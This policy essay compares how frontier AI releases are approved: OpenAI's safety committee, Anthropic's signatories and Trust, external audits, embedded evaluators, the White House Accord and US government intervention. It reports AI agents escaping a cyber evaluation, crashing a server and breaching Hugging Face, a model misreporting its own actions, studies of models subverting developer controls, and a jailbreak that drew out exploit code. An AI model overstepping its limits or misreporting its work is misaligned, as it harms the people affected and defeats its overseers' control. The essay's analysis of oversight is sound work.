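The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract between the foundation and OpenAI that must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Without that last power, the committee could enforce those thresholds but couldn't stop a release if OpenAI had set them too high.

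An approval right normally means that a release needs the committee's signature, whereas a power to halt only lets the committee veto it. The committee may have approval rights over some decisions and only a veto over others, depending on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security". If a routine upgrade doesn't count, the company could release it without asking the committee.

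The attorneys general can enforce the terms. The foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes under the memorandum. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

#### Members and information

Kolter sits on the foundation's board and is not allowed to sit on the company's, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rights and adds that he must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they receive about safety and security.

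These rights help only if the directors themselves are informed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If staff didn't tell the company's board either, Kolter's right to see the board's papers would have made no difference.

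The committee had four members in late 2025, according to an interview with Kolter in Fortune (2025). At the start of September 2026, Kolter was still the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so any other committee member helped run the company whose releases the committee was checking. Delaware's terms required at least one more foundation-only director by late October.

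Paul Christiano joined soon afterwards. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at OpenAI until 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the boards of the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he had joined its board and the safety committee, but described him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is also a senior adviser at the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, where he will take no part in model evaluations or matters involving OpenAI.

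Christiano's appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's requirement. California's wording is stricter. It requires at least one "current" foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the foundation's board, and "current" literally means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

### What OpenAI's approvers did in 2026

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He also said that the committee's requests for more information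 had delayed other models, and that the company had never pushed back.

This shows that the committee can slow a release, but not that it can overrule management, because a delay that managers agree to doesn't test whether the committee could force one on them. There is no public evidence that it has ever stopped a release that management still wanted after hearing its objections. The testimony also falls short of what Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. It gives a number, but only because of a lawsuit, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

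#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's decision to release its Astra model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber abilities, and that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

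The release followed two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes decisions to "we" throughout, names no signer and doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee's approval right covers releases like this one, the committee must have agreed, but *Path to Astra* doesn't confirm that it did. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee examined Astra closely, approved it quickly or left the matter to management.

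It is also unclear what an approver would have measured Astra against. The *Preparedness Framework* contained no specific safeguards for releasing a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached it. Somebody therefore approved the company's most dangerous model to date without a published standard for that level of danger. Not For Private Gain object that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical before updating the framework. They call the safeguards improvised, though that doesn't mean they were weak.

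#### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November reviews

Later in September, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. That article and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both attribute the decision to the company as a whole, and it isn't clear whether Jain, Altman or the committee made it.

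The decision is still evidence for inside sign-off. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and the company gave up a release just before its annual developer event. The staff could recognise a fault that an outsider might have missed, such as a model misreporting its own actions. However, the decision doesn't show what would have happened if the safety staff had objected and Altman had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where most of that year's incidents with its agents had happened.

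The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November could prompt such objections earlier, since someone reviewing a model before internal deployment doesn't yet face a launch deadline. But review by the Safety Advisory Group appears to be optional, so a model could move to the next stage without the group seeing it. A firmer rule would specify which stages need the group's advice and who signs off on each.

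### Anthropic's signatories and its Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both sign off on releases. The officer is in charge of carrying out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and in 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders. A co-founder has the knowledge and standing to stop a launch, but also owns part of the company that profits from it.

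The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from the business. As Anthropic described it in 2023, it has five trustees who own no stake in the company and choose their own successors. Christiano was among the first five. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one of the company's five directors at first, and a majority within about four years. It therefore influences releases mostly through the directors it elects.

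Version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 2025, also required the two signatories to send their decision and the evidence behind it to the board and the Trust before going ahead. The trustees could object, but Anthropic didn't need their agreement. The current policy requires their agreement only for risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals.

Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. The required majority rises as the Trust gains board seats. Anthropic included this provision because the Trust was an experiment and might have faults. But shareholders could also use the provision to weaken the Trust for slowing a profitable release, if nearly all of them agreed.

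OpenAI's shareholders don't have this option, since only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. But the foundation's board could give up the special shares that carry this power. It would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. OpenAI may also sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the sale.

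### Responsibility and independence

The signers at the two AI companies work under quite different conditions from those who certify medicines and accounts:

| Signer | Who appoints or employs the signer | What the signer judges against | What the signer risks by wrongly approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | The manufacturer | A specification that a regulator has approved | Suspension and penalties under national law |
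| Chief executive and finance chief (US accounts) | The company's board | Accounting rules and securities law | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful false certification |
| OpenAI's leadership | The company's board | OpenAI's own framework | No penalty specific to the approval |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's mission, beyond OpenAI's thresholds if necessary | No penalty specific to the approval |
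| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Anthropic's own policy | No penalty specific to the approval |

A chief executive is not an independent approver, and neither is a staff safety adviser, whose career depends on the people asking for approval.

OpenAI's committee comes closer, because no manager sits on it and the foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission. But Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. Even a director with no personal stake may notice that a successful launch would add billions to a charity that funds medical research. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation's board can replace the committee's members.

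The committee also depends on the company for staff and resources. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The company must provide the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So the committee could probably get its own analysts if the foundation asked for them. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation "a grantmaking organization".

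The Qualified Person shows that a signer can be useful without being independent. An employee who could lose the right to practise has a reason to refuse a bad batch even when the employer wants to ship it. Lawmakers could create a similar incentive at AI companies by licensing the signers, protecting them from dismissal and making them personally liable. California's SB 53 already protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but its fines would fall only on the company, even if a signer knowingly approved a dangerous model.

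However, personal penalties would be hard to apply to a judgement that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement is an opinion, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the signer didn't hold it. A Qualified Person certifies that a batch matches its specification, which is either true or false. It would be easier to penalise false statements of fact like that one. The law could require the signer to certify that the company ran every test it had promised, that the safety report includes all the results, and that nobody removed an objection from the record.

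## The case for sign-off by outside reviewers

A signer's certificate that the company ran every promised test is worth more if someone outside the company can check it. Supporters of outside review also want outsiders to judge the system itself. They argue that a company should not be the only judge of its own system, however honest its staff, and that independent specialists can judge it faster and more skillfully than a ministry.

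*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this view. A company's safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Even without that pressure, members of a close-knit team can talk each other out of their doubts. Outsiders are more sceptical, and those who work with several developers can share with one what they learned at another. Outside reviewers have also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

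But the outsiders in those cases worked for governments, at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which weakens the claim that private specialists have more skill. Brundage and colleagues accept that public bodies can do this work well but doubt that they can do enough of it. Frontier models change quickly, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand them. Their proposal would also avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Private auditors, commercial and non-profit, would do most of the examining, while governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

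Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that already evaluate models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers stand to gain if demand for evaluations grows.

### Testing, auditing and approving

"External review" can mean testing a model, auditing a company or approving a release. A tester examines one model to find out what it can do or tends to do, for instance by seeing whether it can break into vulnerable software. An auditor examines the company's controls, checking whether staff ran the tests that the framework requires and reported the bad results, and whether the model that customers use has the same filters as the one tested.

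Suppose testers find that a model can write working attack code, and the developer replies that its filters are good enough. The testers have done their job, and their contract determines whether they can tell anyone else. An auditor who finds that the company skipped a test can report this, perhaps to the board. In both cases the company may still release the model immediately, because it doesn't need approval from the testers or the auditor.

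Outside reviewers have mostly tested models, often with little access. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most evaluators had no more access to a model than the public did. Few looked at how the company made decisions. Developers that shared private information could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers didn't name their evaluators.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

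Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The auditors would need secure access to the developer's unpublished information. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

Outside reviewers would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the developer. A developer runs many models, including internal versions with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find nothing wrong with the public version and never see the others. The company might also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so that the finding no longer applies to what customers use.

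A system can also be unsafe even when its individual parts are safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause harm when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many small steps. Strong protection for the public service is of little use if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research computer.

Auditors would check records of how the company uses its computing hardware, which could reveal a training run or an internal deployment that nobody had mentioned. They would interview staff to learn whether the company makes decisions the way its policies describe.

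#### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far people can rely on an audit's conclusion. They range from level 1, where the auditor mostly trusts what the company says, to level 4, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
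|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; systems the company hasn't disclosed | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Partial access to the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; records of decisions; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
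| 3 (high) | Several years | Full access to every model; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice; checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

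Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They count an earlier review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, among the first level 1 audits. The review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year if companies invested in it. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but were unsure about both.

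Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Time matters more. A level 2 audit takes months, and developers sometimes release new models within weeks of each other, so an auditor who had to start again with every model could not keep up.

The proposed solution is for auditors to examine each part of a company's work as often as it changes. They would review governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for daily changes to the system. A finding would lapse if the company changed something important that the finding relied on. Auditors would already know the company when a new model was ready, which largely answers the objection that outsiders always arrive late.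 But nobody has yet agreed how big a change must be to require a new review.

Level 2 is the lowest level that could support an approval. At that level, an auditor might report that they had repeated the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. A named signer inside the company could certify the same kinds of facts, but a level 1 auditor would mostly have to take the signer's word for them.

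However, a company can follow a lax procedure perfectly, so the auditor also needs an outside standard to judge the procedure itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet. Karnofsky raised much the same problem about approval in 2024. This problem is less serious for an audit, where poor criteria lead to a poor report, than for approval, where they may lead the reviewer to block a useful model or let a dangerous one through.

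#### Independence and disagreement

Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and others on the team would have to disclose any they own. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and people moving between a developer and its auditor would have to observe a waiting period. The fee could not depend on the result, though the company might still pay it. An oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

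These rules are hard to apply because the field is small and many of the best-qualified people hold shares in AI companies or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as specialists under an independent lead auditor. They recognise that the lead auditor could become a front for the specialist, and suggest having lead auditors personally sign their findings. Financial audits have improved where lead auditors had to do this.

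If the auditor and the company disagree, the company may correct factual errors and have its objections recorded. An arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The board and executives would get the full report, regulators would sometimes get it, and the public would get a shortened version. The proposal doesn't include a power to stop a release.

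### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Microsoft did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

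The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company undertakes to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
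3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. Designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The external reviewer therefore audits the company's controls. A company whose controls worked as designed could get a good report even if it planned to release very dangerous models. A reviewer who disagrees with management can take the matter to the board committee, but the Accord doesn't give them a right to delay a release or to publish.

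According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the signatories also did not specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which methods to use or what the committee must do about a serious problem. The Accord creates no legal duty and no penalty, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

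Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, gives more details of the timetable.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor; announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
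| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company is to hire an auditor a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which is an odd order. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but couldn't yet judge it against a common minimum. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so they may largely write the standards themselves. The wording on the board committee is also weaker than the rest, since a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed would still have kept its promise.

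### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, but belongs to another organisation. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before general release. Such a test comes too late to prevent harm during internal deployment and would not reveal faults in the developer's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some internal uses.

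Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This also counts against requiring approval only for general release, since an approver who first saw a model at that stage would have no say over its internal use.

#### Anthropic's evaluators

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators this kind of access. Its first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

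Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains a similar principle, that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it does have business with Anthropic that it could lose.

METR is further removed from Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

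Anthropic's reason for this arrangement is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see that information and publish conclusions based on it. Readers still have to trust the evaluators, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone.

#### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the work also supported its commitments under the Accord.

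Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest example of how such access works. It describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

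Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

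Apollo will publish two reports under conditions quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

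Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and the logs don't settle the matter. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn how serious the missing information was.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises the choice of assessors but argues the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He appears to be right, since an ordinary researcher at OpenAI doesn't need approval for each colleague they talk to. Narrower access may still suit a pilot, and OpenAI has said it plans further embedded work. The pilots also focus on training and internal use, where the 2026 breaches began, and are not designed to test whether a model is safe for general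 release.

### What reviewers can do when they disagree

The table sorts these arrangements by the work involved and the reviewer's options after a disagreement.

| Arrangement | Kind of review | What the reviewer can do after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional testing of a final model | Testing | Tell the developer; publish if the contract allows |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Auditing, including tests | Report to the board, sometimes to regulators, and in shortened form to the public |
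| External auditor under the White House Accord | Auditing | Report to the board committee |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing and auditing | Report to Anthropic; reporting standards remain unsettled |
| METR at Anthropic | Testing and auditing | Publish its risk assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Mostly testing, with some auditing of safeguards | Publish, and explain what OpenAI withheld |
| METR at OpenAI | Testing models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a preliminary plan to audit its monitoring | Report under the pilot's publication terms |
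| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Auditing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Report to OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Testing, by studying the inner workings of models during training | Tell OpenAI's researchers; publish some findings |

None of these reviewers has the right to veto or even delay a release. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Reports from OpenAI's pilots may also appear after a model's release, because the pilots run for weeks or months and are not tied to a launch.

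Defenders reply that publishing a finding can make it hard to ignore. A bad report may drive away customers and investors, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. They also want governments to require audits for any AI system bought with public money. This pressure should work well for faults that buyers care about. A hospital will avoid a model that deletes patient records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that a stranger can't use to make a pathogen, even though its own patients might be among the victims.

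Liability could give outside reviewers' findings more force. A developer that releases a model after a written warning can't easily tell a court that nobody saw the danger. Developers do face lawsuits. In November, ITPro reported that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

An audit may also help the defence. Brundage and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a company that passed a credible audit could show that it had taken reasonable care. But if courts gave a short level 1 audit the same weight as a thorough one, developers would have good reason to buy the short one.

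A reviewer without a veto can still persuade someone who has one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so an auditor could stop a model by convincing its members. This is the best answer to the critics, but it works only if the committee receives the full findings before launch. It is also unclear whether OpenAI will use this committee to meet the Accord's requirement, and committees at the other companies may not have the power to halt a release.

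A developer could give an outside reviewer a veto by promising in a contract not to release a model until the reviewer had confirmed certain facts, such as that customers would get the same safeguards the reviewer had tested. But the developer would still choose the reviewer, and could decline to renew the contract after a refusal. A private reviewer could also be wrong, and a developer whose model it blocked would want somewhere to appeal. Brundage and colleagues already rely on governments to set standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, and a reviewer with a veto would need that government backing even more.

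## The case for government approval

A private reviewer can block a release only if the developer has given it that power, whereas a government can pass a law that applies to every developer in its territory, including those that would never hire a reviewer. Officials can also compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups. The people a release might harm can vote against a government, but not against a company's board or its auditor. Supporters of government approval conclude that only a public authority should make the final decision on a high-risk release.

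Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that public safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge. She doesn't think involving officials is enough, however. For oversight to be meaningful and independent, the review must be able to stop a release, and the companies must not help design it.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, supports giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments. It took this position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), even while protesting against the order. It wants a statute to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

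### How a full approval scheme would work

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador (2024) sets out an approval scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need the regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deployment. American drug law has a similar structure, since a company must go to the FDA before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it.

A developer would go through roughly these steps:

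1. Notice. Before training starts, the developer tells the regulator how large the model will be, what it expects the model to be able to do and how it will protect the weights.
2. Permission to train. The regulator can refuse, for instance because thieves could easily steal the finished model.
3. Safety case. After training, the developer submits its safety case to the regulator.
4. Review. The regulator's staff look for gaps in the argument, repeat important tests and run their own.
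5. Permission to deploy. The regulator approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limiting the model to selected users.
6. Monitoring. The developer reports incidents and major changes, and the regulator can withdraw its permission.

The first approval, before training, covers harm during internal use and theft of the weights, which approval at launch may come too late to prevent. But before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so the first decision would rest mostly on forecasts and on the developer's security. The regulator would know much more by the second decision.

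Salvador identifies five difficulties: developers might deploy models without permission, regulators must define what counts as ready, experiments on models must be reliable, safe models should leave the process early, and the paperwork must stay manageable. Defining readiness is the hardest, because a regulator without a clear definition would rely on its own judgement, and no one could prove it wrong if it made either of the two errors of approval. A regulator short of experts might also delegate checks to the developer's own staff, as aviation authorities do with aircraft makers.

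Filtering out safe models is easier, at least at first. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that lawmakers often use the computing power used in training as a threshold. A developer knows that number in advance and a regulator can check it. However, developers can keep a training run just below the threshold, better algorithms achieve more with less computing power, and cheap additional training can give an existing model new abilities. De Mooy would use computing power only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

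### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The United States has no such scheme, but in 2026 the government began to intervene in releases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

The agencies had to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models reach that level. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the first outside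 users.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which is a limited deployment. News reports often describe them as a period before public release, but general release could follow much later. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify.

The order's process is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, so developers are not formally required to take part before releasing a model. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and these include export control. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, linked export control to the order at a congressional hearing in July. He said companies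 now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's path (S&P Global, 2026).

The order gives developers little protection in return. It creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thinks officials are dragging out a review can't sue under it.

The agencies finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies, but not to most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The White House still hadn't done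 so on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported.

This secrecy gives some support to the argument that approval protects incumbents. A large developer that has read the framework can prepare for it during training, while a new competitor has to guess what it requires.

The order may also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to join, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. That risk would be greater under a full approval scheme, because the regulator would hold more information.

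### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used the power that the order had not changed. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defence against cyberattacks.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

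#### The government's reason

The official reason was the risk of foreign espionage and military use. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

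Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The two explanations are compatible, since the jailbreak gave officials a reason to doubt the safeguards, and foreign military intelligence was the user they said they feared. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

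The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

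Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, but its test is specific enough for others to repeat. If the result is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers. One of the eight models was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an American order to Anthropic doesn't affect it. The government may have had other evidence, but it didn't explain in its letter which military uses the models made possible.

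#### How long it lasted and how it ended

Sources give different lengths for the suspension depending on whether they count the export controls or the loss of access. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Users were without it for 19 days, the figure De Mooy gives, because Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some users of Mythos 5 had a shorter wait. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 American institutions.

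The controls ended after negotiations in which Anthropic changed its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

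Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The government thus described its decision as an approval four weeks after an order that disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

It is hard to tell how much the episode improved safety. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the order arrived. The new classifier did close the reported gap, though Anthropic could probably have added it while the model stayed available.

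#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without consulting the public first. Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need formal agreement from the other departments that review licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

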